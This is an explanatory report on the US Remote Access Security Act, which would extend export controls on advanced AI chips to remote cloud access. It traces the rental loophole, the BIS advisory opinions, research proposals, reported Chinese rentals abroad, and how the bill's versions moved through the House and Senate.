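# The Remote Access Security Act: extending US chip export controls to cloud access

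## Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it, 2009–2025

The Remote Access Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would let the Commerce Department regulate the use of export-controlled items over a network, including advanced AI chips that foreign customers rent through a cloud service. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise 2026), and it is now before the Senate Banking Committee.

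### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a government license before certain goods, software or technology may go to certain countries, users or uses. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the legal basis for controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under that statute. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the license requirements apply to three kinds of event: an export from the United States, a re-export from one foreign country to another, and a transfer within a foreign country.

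Whether sending an item to someone requires a license depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. BIS describes sensitive items by their technical specifications and gives each type a number on its Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips carry the number 3A090, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and chips above the performance threshold need a license to go to China. Shipments to some buyers need a license because BIS has put those buyers on its Entity List of restricted organizations. Even an item that could otherwise ship freely needs a license for some uses, for instance if the seller knows the buyer will use it to build missiles.

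The controls on AI chips for China date from October 2022. The preamble to BIS's later *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes their aim as keeping foreign military and intelligence services from using advanced chips for weapons modeling, faster military decisions and mass surveillance. In October 2023 BIS revised the technical thresholds, added countries, and began to require a license for advanced chips going anywhere in the world on behalf of a company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. From then on a Chinese cloud company could not freely put these chips in its own data centers in third countries, but it could still rent access to them in data centers owned by others.

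### The gap, step by step

Suppose a firm in Shanghai wants to train a large AI model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it is not allowed to buy. It approaches a data center company in Malaysia that has no Chinese owner. A US supplier ships the chips to Malaysia, following any export rules that apply to Malaysia, and the Malaysian company installs and keeps them. The Shanghai firm then rents the chips, logs in over the internet, uploads its data and code, trains the model and downloads it. The chips crossed a border once, to reach a customer that was allowed to have them. No chip moves when the Shanghai firm starts work, so there is no export, re-export or transfer that could require a license.

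In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), customers rent computing power over a network while the provider keeps the hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI developers everywhere use IaaS because advanced models need data centers with tens of thousands of specialized chips, and few developers can pay for one up front.

The Chinese firm could also rent from a data center in Virginia. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, treats this as a separate loophole because BIS has different powers over it. When chips leave for Malaysia under a license, BIS can set conditions on who may use them later, although historically it had not done so. When a US company, even a subsidiary of a foreign parent, buys chips for a data center in the United States, nothing leaves the country, so BIS has little to attach conditions to.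 Tan suspects that Chinese firms prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home, but there is little evidence about rentals inside the United States.

### The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014

BIS took its position long before anyone rented AI chips at scale. In October 2008 an inquirer asked how the EAR applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing, then new businesses that let customers store data and run programs on remote machines. BIS (2009) replied in a letter of January 13 that providing computing capacity is a service that falls outside the EAR, because the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sends the customer controlled software, or manuals and instructions that are not public, only that transmission is an export.

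A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider also did not count as the exporter of the customer's results, because the customer took the main benefit from them. A customer abroad could not be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. So a foreign user could ordinarily run a computation on American hardware and receive the results abroad without anyone being an exporter.

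BIS confirmed that one restriction still applied to cloud services. Section 744.6 of the EAR forbids "US persons" to perform, without a license, services that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone located in the country. But the rule applies only if the provider knows its service will assist such work, or is aware of a high probability that it will. The inquirer had told BIS that providers could not see what their customers were running, and providers did not have to ask who was running it, so they would seldom know enough to break the rule.

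The EAR already restricted some remote use at the time. A license exception for computers, called APP, barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using machines exported under it, either in person or remotely. BIS kept that restriction for individual machines but held that it did not apply to a cloud in which a job may run on any of many computers and nobody can tell which one a given user reached. Identifying the machines is easier in AI training today, because customers tend to reserve a particular cluster with a particular type of chip.

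On November 13, 2014, BIS extended the reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which dealt with online stores whose customers run a program on a server instead of downloading it. The foreign user of a US server sends data in and gets processed data back, so no software is exported. Foreign government users could therefore run certain restricted encryption software on a US server without a license. DeButts (2014) counted this as BIS's third opinion on cloud services; the second dates from 2011.

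An advisory opinion is a letter about one inquirer's facts, and BIS cautioned in 2009 that different facts could create different obligations. Wise notes that cloud companies nonetheless based their compliance work on this reading for nearly twenty years.

### What researchers proposed

The chip controls of October 2022 made the old letters much more important. In May 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, published an early legal analysis, *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*. Controls based on the item, the end user or the end use apply only to goods, software and technology, so none of them covered a cloud service. The only other possible legal basis was the rule on US persons. BIS arguably had the statutory authority to forbid US persons to supply China with computing power from controlled chips, but it had never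 done so.

CSET doubted that this control would work, because it applied only if a US person took part in the sale. A separately incorporated foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company is not a US person, and a foreign provider could avoid the control by taking Americans off its China sales team. No other country had an equivalent control, so American companies would bear most of the burden. Providers also had no obligation to record where their customers were or which chips they used, so the government would have trouble showing what a provider knew. CSET advised against trying to cut off all Chinese users under the existing rules. It left some options for later study, including making IaaS directly controllable under the EAR, which is broadly what the bill does.

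Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that renting chips gives a government more control than selling them. Once a buyer in China has a chip, the US government cannot take it back, limit its use or stop the buyer from pooling it with thousands of others. A provider that rents out chips knows how much computing power each customer uses and can shut off access at any time. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban like the one in a July 2023 bill in Congress, which would have prohibited actors in China and Macau from using controlled chips through the cloud. They expected such a ban to reduce American providers' market share and lead China to turn to its own chips or to other suppliers.

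Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks instead, modeled on banks' checks against money laundering. The checks would apply above a threshold of total computing operations. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate this total by multiplying the hours by the chip's speed, without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold near the amount of computing used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which in 2023 would have covered only a handful of customers. Providers would identify customers above the threshold, find out who directed and owned them and roughly what the computing was for, and report high-risk customers to the government. BIS could then require a license for above-threshold computing sold to companies on the Entity List. Egan and Heim did not want to extend export controls beyond that list until the checks had shown how large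 the risk was.

The paper acknowledged that AI developers could split training runs across accounts or providers, much as bank customers learned to split transactions to stay under the reporting limit. It also noted that some cloud services encrypt the customer's work so that even the provider cannot inspect it, and that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Enforcement could also lapse, as it did in banking. Regulators left the US reporting rules unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and banks largely ignored them until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

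Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, made the same case for precision to BIS in December 2023, when the bureau was taking comments on its chip rules. In March 2024 Heim and colleagues expanded the proposal to give cloud providers four jobs: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and refusing service to those who break the rules. They found that providers could probably use information they already hold to distinguish a large training run from other work and measure its size, but not to establish what data a model had trained on.

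The argument that rented computing can be monitored and cut off holds only if the provider is willing to do both. An American provider answers to American regulators, but in the Malaysian example a Malaysian company controls access. It may have signed its Chinese customer for five to seven years, the contract length Tan reports for much of the region's capacity. Tan adds that cloud providers can monitor customers' workloads but generally say they do not. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme would succeed only if other countries adopted it too, since customers could otherwise move to wherever oversight was lightest.

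In a January 2024 comment, CSET (2024) recommended that BIS not impose controls on American companies that rent computing to Chinese entities. CSET considered Chinese cloud companies' own data centers abroad the most worrying channel, which the October 2023 rule had already addressed.

### Who was renting, and how much

The first detailed public evidence came from Chinese procurement records. In 2024, Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents and identified at least 11 state-linked entities that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services, in a report VOA carried as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. Shenzhen University spent only $27,996 on an Amazon Web Services account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which it bought through a Chinese intermediary. An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought 500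 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. A contractor filled that order in April 2024, and in May the United States put the university on the Entity List, partly for acquiring quantum technology that could help China's military. Reuters could not identify the cloud provider, so the case is better evidence that the institute wanted restricted chips than that it used them through the cloud.

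By 2025 the renters included China's largest technology companies. TechSpot's *Alibaba, ByteDance moving AI training offshore* describes a steady shift to leased clusters abroad since Washington tightened controls that April on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centers, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) relayed while the Malaysian government looked into it. The Journal story, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), quotes an investor in a fund that signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian site. The fund's pitch was that "we should move fast before the rules tighten up."

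The best-documented single contract is in Indonesia. *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on another Wall Street Journal investigation, traces the chips from Nvidia to the US server maker Aivres and then to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 racks of 72 chips each, 2,304 in all, and had them in place in Jakarta by October 2025. Aivres had already found the customer, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Neither Indosat nor INF Tech was on the Entity List, INF Tech said it did no military research, and lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal. Tan judges that 2,300 such chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one.

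Tencent's reported arrangement in Japan is several times larger. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Datasection, a Japanese company, had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts from one customer for a large part of its 15,000 Blackwell processors. People familiar with the deal told the newspaper that the customer was Tencent, acting through a third party. Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI chips* quotes the report. The chips are in a data center near Osaka, according to Benzinga (2025). Datasection has never confirmed that Tencent is the customer. It describes the end customer only as one of the world's largest cloud companies, and nearly all its AI revenue passes through a single Tokyo intermediary, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*.

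Nobody knows how much US computing power China rents in total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower bounds in "H100-equivalents", a unit that converts chips of different speeds into a number of Nvidia H100s. For the upper bound, King started with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out computing, and capacity that leading US AI laboratories already occupy. That left about 9 million that anyone might rent, so the upper bound is a poor guide to Chinese use. The lower bound, 670,000, is the sum of the Chinese rentals that journalists and companies have reported, including some capacity not yet online. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound, which would still raise the computing power available to China in 2026 by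 more than 60 percent.

### Attempts to act before 2026

The US government first tried to identify foreign cloud customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for identity checks, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American IaaS providers. According to VOA's summary, providers would have had to verify users of large AI models and report to the government when one used their services to train a large model capable of "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The Secretary of Commerce could also have barred particular customers. The department had not finalized the rule by August 2024. Even a final version would not have covered the Malaysian example, because the proposal applied only to American cloud services.

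The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on January 15, 2025, addressed the problem by regulating chip shipments. It required a license to send advanced chips to any end user in any country, with exceptions and a streamlined authorization for approved data centers. BIS would consider the destination, the amount of computing power and the security terms the recipient accepted. Under the rule, BIS could have reviewed the shipment to the data center in Malaysia and set conditions before the chips left. The rule did not classify renting as an export, and Tan calls its steps on cloud access limited, but Tom's Hardware reports that it would have prevented the INF Tech deal.

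Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. The deadline was May 15, 2025, but on May 12 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, as the law firm Wiley described in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told the bureau not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*.

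The next day BIS issued a policy statement, which it presented as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. BIS (2025) said that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in Country Group D:5 countries or Macau. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* explains that shipments to IaaS providers might need a license if the chips would be used to train models for parties headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The statement was guidance, not a new regulation, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) notes that it gave exporters "knowledge" of the risk, the element that triggers a license requirement under the end-use controls.

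The scope of the warning was unclear. BIS had described the danger of training access broadly enough to cover almost any large model, but Reed Smith read the license requirement as still depending on a military-intelligence end use or end user in each case. A start-up building models for banks and hospitals could say it had neither. Indosat's racks were in place in Jakarta five months after the warning, and the Tencent contracts became public two months after that. BIS did not write a binding rule for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies until November 2026.

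## What the bill says and how it passed the House, 2024 to January 2026

While BIS was trying to address cloud access through shipment licenses and guidance, Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, set out to change the statute. His bill adds the term "remote access" to ECRA and lets the government regulate it alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The House has passed the bill twice, as H.R. 8152 in September 2024 and, with different wording, as H.R. 2683 in January 2026.

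The bill would give BIS the power to regulate remote access, but neither version that the House passed bans rentals itself or sets a deadline for BIS to ban them. Under the bill alone, the Shanghai firm could go on renting chips in Malaysia until BIS issued a regulation using the new power. Some descriptions of the bill go further than its text. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) described it as prohibiting foreign entities from using controlled items remotely without a license. Lawler told the House in 2024 that once the bill was law, all chip exports, "including through the cloud, will be prohibited", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2024).

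### The definition of remote access

BIS could use the new power only over activity that meets the bill's definition of remote access. In the version printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the term means a foreign person using a network to reach an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. The access must happen on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", and the Secretary of Commerce must have determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

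"Foreign person" is an existing term in ECRA. It covers individuals who are not US citizens, permanent residents or protected persons such as refugees, and organizations that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there. A British university and a Chinese military institute are both foreign persons. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Delaware is not, although the parent company's employees in Shanghai would be if they logged in themselves.

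The definition covers software and technology as well as chips, because all of them count as "items." US jurisdiction follows American items abroad, so a Blackwell chip in a Malaysian data center qualifies. An item does not have to be on the Commerce Control List. Baker McKenzie reads the definition as covering IaaS as well as software as a service, the server-run programs that BIS's 2014 opinion had left mostly outside the rules.

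The user must connect through a network, which can be the internet, a cloud service or a private link. The connection does not have to cross a border, so the bill would also cover rentals inside the United States. A foreign customer of a data center in Virginia meets this part of the definition even when working from an office across the street. Working on site does not count as remote access, so the Chinese engineers who carried their data to Malaysia might fall outside the definition if they did all their work inside the data center.

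The four words about fault come from criminal law and range from acting with a deliberate aim to carelessness about a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Rep. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the bill reassures innocent companies that they will not be liable if someone hacks them, according to the committee's *Markup of Various Measures* (2025). But the text is unclear about whose fault matters. Grammatically, the phrase describes access "by a foreign person", and a hacker's access is always purposeful. A hacked company is safe only if the words refer to the company's own fault, so that a break-in it took reasonable care to prevent does not count.

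The main limit on the bill's reach is the Secretary's finding. The bill's definition of "remote access" covers only access that the Secretary has found risky, so BIS gains no new power over other access. Baker McKenzie infers that the bill may not affect some cloud services. The standard is easy to meet, however, because the Secretary need only find that the use "could" pose a serious risk. The bill leaves open whether one finding can cover a whole class of chips or must concern a particular use or customer, and it does not require the Secretary to publish the finding.

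### How the term fits into ECRA

The bill amends ten sections of ECRA, mostly by inserting "remote access" into existing lists of what the government may control. The central change is to section 1753, which currently gives the President authority over the movement of items and over certain activities of US persons, such as help with foreign weapons programs. The bill adds a third subject, remote access to items by a foreign person, and instructs the President to "regulate" it.

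Rep. Gabe Amo, the Rhode Island Democrat who managed the 2026 debate for the minority, said the bill "demands that the administration act". Section 1753 partly supports this, because it says the President "shall control" the listed subjects. But that command already applies to exports, and BIS still allows most of them without a license. BIS would have the same discretion over remote access. The word "regulate" is probably also broad enough to cover lighter measures than a license requirement, such as the KYC checks that Egan and Heim proposed.

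The bill adds remote access to the licensing procedure in Section 1756. It refers to authorization to "provide remote access to" items, which suggests that the cloud provider would normally apply for the license, as an exporter does now.

Section 1760 covers violations and penalties. BIS can already fine a violator, revoke its licenses and bar it from exporting. Under the bill, BIS could also bar a violator from using controlled items remotely or from providing such use to others. False statements to the government in connection with remote access would also become violations. This matters because a provider or BIS may have to rely mostly on a customer's own account of who it is and what it is training.

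ECRA reserves criminal penalties, including up to 20 years in prison, for willful violations. The word "negligent" in the new definition might have cast doubt on that, so the definition's last sentence rules out lowering the mental state ("mens rea") that prosecutors must prove. A merely careless provider could face a civil penalty but not a criminal conviction.

The bill also requires the Secretary to keep the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees "fully and currently informed" of any planned regulation on remote access. The Secretary must explain, in a classified setting if necessary, the security risk, how the regulation would address it, and the regulation's possible effect on the US economy. The text states that this duty does not require the Secretary to get the committees' approval before using the new power.

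### The Malaysian rental under the bill

Suppose the bill becomes law and BIS wants to regulate the Shanghai firm's rental of Blackwell chips in Malaysia. The rental has the basic features of remote access because a foreign company in Shanghai uses American chips over the internet, under a contract that both sides signed knowingly. The Secretary would first have to determine that using such chips, for example to train large AI models, could pose a serious risk to national security, and would also have to inform the two committees of the planned regulation.

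BIS would then write the regulation. It might require a license to give companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 countries remote use of chips above a certain performance. It could instead limit the rule to customers on the Entity List, or to very large amounts of computing. Either way, the Malaysian company would have to find out who its customer was.

If the regulation covered the Shanghai firm, the Malaysian company would apply for a license, and BIS could grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. Renting chips to the firm without a license would be a violation even though the company is not American and the chips never moved. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS could bring enforcement cases against non-US parties. Collecting a fine in Malaysia might be difficult, but BIS could also cut the company off from American exports, a serious threat to a business that needs a steady supply of new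 chips.

### H.R. 8152, 2024

Lawler introduced the first version on April 29, 2024, with two Democrats, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Jasmine Crockett of Texas, and one Republican, Rich McCormick of Georgia. Under that text, any network access by a foreign person to any item under US jurisdiction counted as remote access, and the government did not have to find a risk (Bill Sponsor, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2024). The Secretary could also extend the term by regulation to "any other form of access", a phrase broad enough to cover engineers working on site.

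The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by unanimous consent on May 16, according to Open States. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying it out would cost about $8 million through 2029, according to LegiStorm's *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act* (2024). Lawler also tried unsuccessfully to enact the original definition through an amendment to that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill to which members often attach other measures (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 118–36*, 2024).

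Before the floor vote, the sponsors narrowed the bill. Rep. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, said they had used feedback from the Biden administration to "appropriately scope" it. The new definition covered only items on the Commerce Control List, and only when using them might pose a serious risk. It gave examples: training an AI model that could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, automate cyberattacks or escape human control; using a quantum computer for purposes such as offensive cyber operations; and using hacking tools. The words "such as" introduced these examples, so the definition was not limited to them. The wording of the AI examples closely follows the definition of a high-risk AI model in Executive Order 14110. The text also mentioned "countries of concern" without naming any.

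The House passed this version by voice vote on September 9, 2024, after a short debate in which nobody opposed it. It was part of a package of China bills that Speaker Mike Johnson had promoted, according to Akin's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024). U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) shows that the Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to the Banking Committee. POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act* lists no later action, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

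### H.R. 2683, 2025 to January 2026

On April 7, 2025, Lawler reintroduced the bill as H.R. 2683. The original cosponsors were the Democrats Crockett and Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California and the Republicans McCormick, John Moolenaar and Bill Huizenga, the last two from Michigan. The *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) restores the broad definition of April 2024 in place of the narrower one the House had passed. It also adds wording in several places to make clear that the law would apply to companies that provide remote access as well as to those that use it.

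The Foreign Affairs Committee replaced the broad definition after two days, adopting a substitute on April 9 that Lawler had negotiated with Democrats. Meeks told the committee that the changes required a national security justification for any new regulation and added the duty to consult Congress. Lawler said the sponsors had worked directly with BIS on the bill's language. The committee then approved the bill 51 to 0.

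The versions differ mainly in how they limit the government's power:

| | Introduced April 2024 and April 2025 | Passed House September 2024 | Passed House January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Any under US jurisdiction | Those on the Commerce Control List | Any under US jurisdiction |
| Risk required | None | Use may pose a serious risk | Secretary determines that use could pose a serious risk |
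| Example uses | None | Certain AI models, quantum computers, hacking tools | None |
| Countries named | None | None | None |
| Fault required | None | None | At least negligence |
| Power to add other forms of access | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to inform Congress | No | No | Yes |

The 2026 text covers more items than the 2024 text and gives no examples to guide the Secretary, but it requires a decision by a named official and a report to Congress.

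Lawler next tried to add the remote access provision to the fiscal 2026 NDAA. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated September 2, contains the same definition and consultation duty that the House passed four months later. The Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, and this one had many competitors. The amendment numbers in the House Rules Committee's *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 3838)* (2025) run past 1,100. The NDAA became law on December 18, 2025, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3838 (119th) Congressional Activities*, without the remote access provision. Less than four weeks later, Amo told the House that US law still did not explicitly cover remote access.

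The House took up H.R. 2683 on January 12, 2026, under suspension of the rules, a procedure for bills with broad support that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. All four speakers supported the bill. Huizenga, who had held a subcommittee hearing on export control loopholes the previous November, said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Amo also criticized President Trump for rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it.

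Rep. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and cosponsor, described a narrower bill than the one before the House. He said it defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. He also gave three examples of high-risk activities: surveillance that undermines human rights, training AI models for purposes such as weapons of mass destruction or automated cyberattacks, and using offensive cyber tools. The text in the Congressional Record lists no countries or uses. The AI and cyber examples resemble language in the 2024 version, but the country list and the surveillance example do not appear in any version introduced or passed in the House. A floor speech cannot add limits to a statute, so under the passed text BIS could regulate access from any foreign country if the Secretary made the necessary finding.

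The House passed the bill 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting. All 202 Democrats who voted supported it, and Republicans split 167 to 22, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Monday, January 12th, 2026* (2026). The roll call in the Congressional Record (2026) lists Thomas Massie of Kentucky, Chip Roy of Texas and Andy Biggs of Arizona among the opponents. Four other opponents, Tim Burchett, Scott Perry, Keith Self and Sheri Biggs, sat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee had 52 members when it approved the bill 51 to 0, so at least three of the four had voted for it there.

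None of the 22 explained their vote during the debate. Twenty of them also opposed the next bill that evening, which extended trade preferences for African countries. This is weak evidence, but it makes it seem more likely that they often vote against bills brought up this way than that they shared an objection to controlling cloud access.

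## Supporters, critics and the Senate in 2026

The Senate received H.R. 2683 on January 13, 2026, the day after the House vote, and sent it to the Banking Committee. The committee already had a companion bill, S. 3519, which Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced on December 17, 2025. His cosponsors were Democrats Ron Wyden of Oregon and Chris Coons of Delaware and Republican Tom Cotton of Arkansas. As of June 2026, the congressional records for both bills listed no action after referral to the committee. Both bills expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

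### A narrower companion

S. 3519 has the same title as its House companion and also inserts "remote access" throughout ECRA, but the two bills have little else in common. The Senate bill defines the term so that BIS would have much less to regulate.

| | H.R. 2683, as passed by the House | S. 3519, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Any under US jurisdiction | Those on the Commerce Control List |
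| Service | Any network connection | IaaS only |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| User's location | Anywhere but the item's location | Outside the United States, and not at the item's location |
| Risk required | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Fault required | At least negligence | None stated |
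| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

The Senate bill's examples of risky uses include training AI models that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, using offensive cyber tools, and conducting surveillance designed to undermine human rights. The bill closely resembles the one Rep. Baumgartner described on the House floor in January, including the phrase "foreign persons of concern" and the mention of Hong Kong and Macau. He was apparently describing the Senate's text while the House voted on its own bill.

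The Senate bill goes further than the House bill in one respect, because it counts a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. It would therefore cover a Chinese firm's Delaware subsidiary, which is not a foreign person under the House bill, if the subsidiary's staff logged in from abroad.

If a Shanghai firm rented Blackwell chips from a Malaysian company, the rental would fit the Senate definition except, perhaps, for the risk finding. The phrase "has demonstrated" seems to call for evidence from actual use, and a firm training models for ordinary commercial purposes may not provide any. BIS could argue that other Chinese users have already shown the danger of such chips, but the text does not make clear whether that would be enough.

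S. 3519 would also require the Commerce Department to publish a report within a year on how to reduce compliance costs, protect privacy and speed up licensing. The department would have to hold a public roundtable with industry first.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Lawler had already tried twice to attach his bill to the NDAA. On June 17, 2026, he tried again with an amendment to the fiscal 2027 version, H.R. 8800. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Lawler, 2026) uses the House-passed definition, including the word "negligent", rather than the Senate's. Lawler's later version opens with the same definition.

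The amendment never reached a vote. The House could consider only the amendments that its Rules Committee had selected from a pool numbered past 1,300. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists 320 selected amendments, and Lawler's is not among them. The underlying bill probably does not contain the provision either, since Lawler drafted his amendment to add it to the text the House then took up. The House passed the NDAA 216 to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

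Three other chip bills did better in the Senate. They were due to go into the manager's amendment, a package of changes assembled by the senators in charge of the NDAA, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July 15 news report carried on Senator Jim Banks's website:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the existing limits on selling the most advanced chips into law and set conditions on sales of other advanced chips, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it.
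- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have safeguards, such as location checks, that help detect smuggling, as Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, explains.
- The MATCH Act concerns the equipment used to make chips. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), which appears to carry its text, would have US agencies work with allies to identify the most important machines and factories to control.

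The report does not mention the Remote Access Security Act. According to Semafor, the three bills also have powerful opponents, including the White House. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, called in November for a defense bill that would not harm the AI chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). Opposition to those bills is poor evidence of opposition to Lawler's, because a company or official could object to new limits on chip sales but accept limits on rentals.

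In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed NDAA with a version that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. On November 18, Rehman wrote that the final bill was still under negotiation and that a text was expected in December. Negotiators could still add a remote access provision, but they could not cite a House vote in favor of Lawler's amendment.

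### Voluntary reporting as an alternative

On June 26, 2026, Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Rep. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act, which takes a different approach to the same problem. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said American companies needed "legal clarity" before they would report bad actors, which implies that some now hold back for fear of breaking the law.

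Gottheimer said the Cloud Security Act was meant to stop adversaries from "renting what they can't buy", almost the same words Rep. Huizenga had used for Lawler's bill. But the act would not require a license for any rental or require providers to look for misuse. The sponsors presented it as a measure for US-based providers, so it would probably do little about rentals from foreign ones, such as INF Tech's in Indonesia. A provider might also see nothing suspicious in a rental that breaks no rule. The two bills are compatible, and Moolenaar has sponsored both. If BIS had a licensing rule, voluntary reports could help it find customers who evade the rule.

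### The case for the bill

Supporters start by arguing that export controls treat buying chips and renting access to them inconsistently. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors a hard line on China, endorses the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It argues that Chinese entities have already used American chips through cloud platforms to train and run AI models, and says the bill would make cloud access "subject to the same rules as a physical shipment."

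The endorsement treats the House and Senate bills as one and overstates what either would do. It says that adversaries could no longer reach controlled technology remotely, but neither bill forbids any rental until BIS writes a regulation. It also says that closing the gap requires KYC checks by cloud providers, but neither bill mandates them. Its claim that BIS had no authority to require a license is also too sweeping, since CSET had pointed in 2023 to BIS's power over US persons. A firmer argument is that ECRA does not mention remote access, so any rule BIS writes without new legislation depends on interpreting a statute written about other things.

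Supporters also argue that computing power is the main American advantage in AI. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on June 11 that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than the best from Huawei, its main Chinese rival, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. If those figures are right, each Blackwell chip a Chinese company rents abroad is worth several Huawei chips it could buy at home. King's lower-bound estimate suggests that such rentals are already significant.

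FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) lists remote cloud access among China's ways of catching up, along with smuggling, domestic chip production and "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The letter warns that these efforts could erase the American lead and asks Congress to include five measures in the NDAA.

Some of the bill's most prominent backers have served on the House Select Committee on China. FDD Action lists Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, who has served as the committee's senior Democrat, among the cosponsors of H.R. 2683.

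### Objections and replies

The most developed criticism comes from researchers writing about cloud controls in general, some of them before Lawler introduced his bill. Other objections concern the bill's wording.

Under Baker McKenzie's reading of the House definition, BIS could in principle regulate a German engineer's use of design software on an American server, although Congress debated the bill almost entirely as a measure about China and AI. Supporters can reply that ECRA already gives BIS similarly broad power over exports, which it uses selectively, and that a law limited to today's AI chips would soon be out of date. The Secretary must also make the risk finding first, but the standard is so low that the limit depends mostly on the Secretary's restraint. The Senate bill addresses the objection about breadth much better because it names the countries and limits the service to IaaS.

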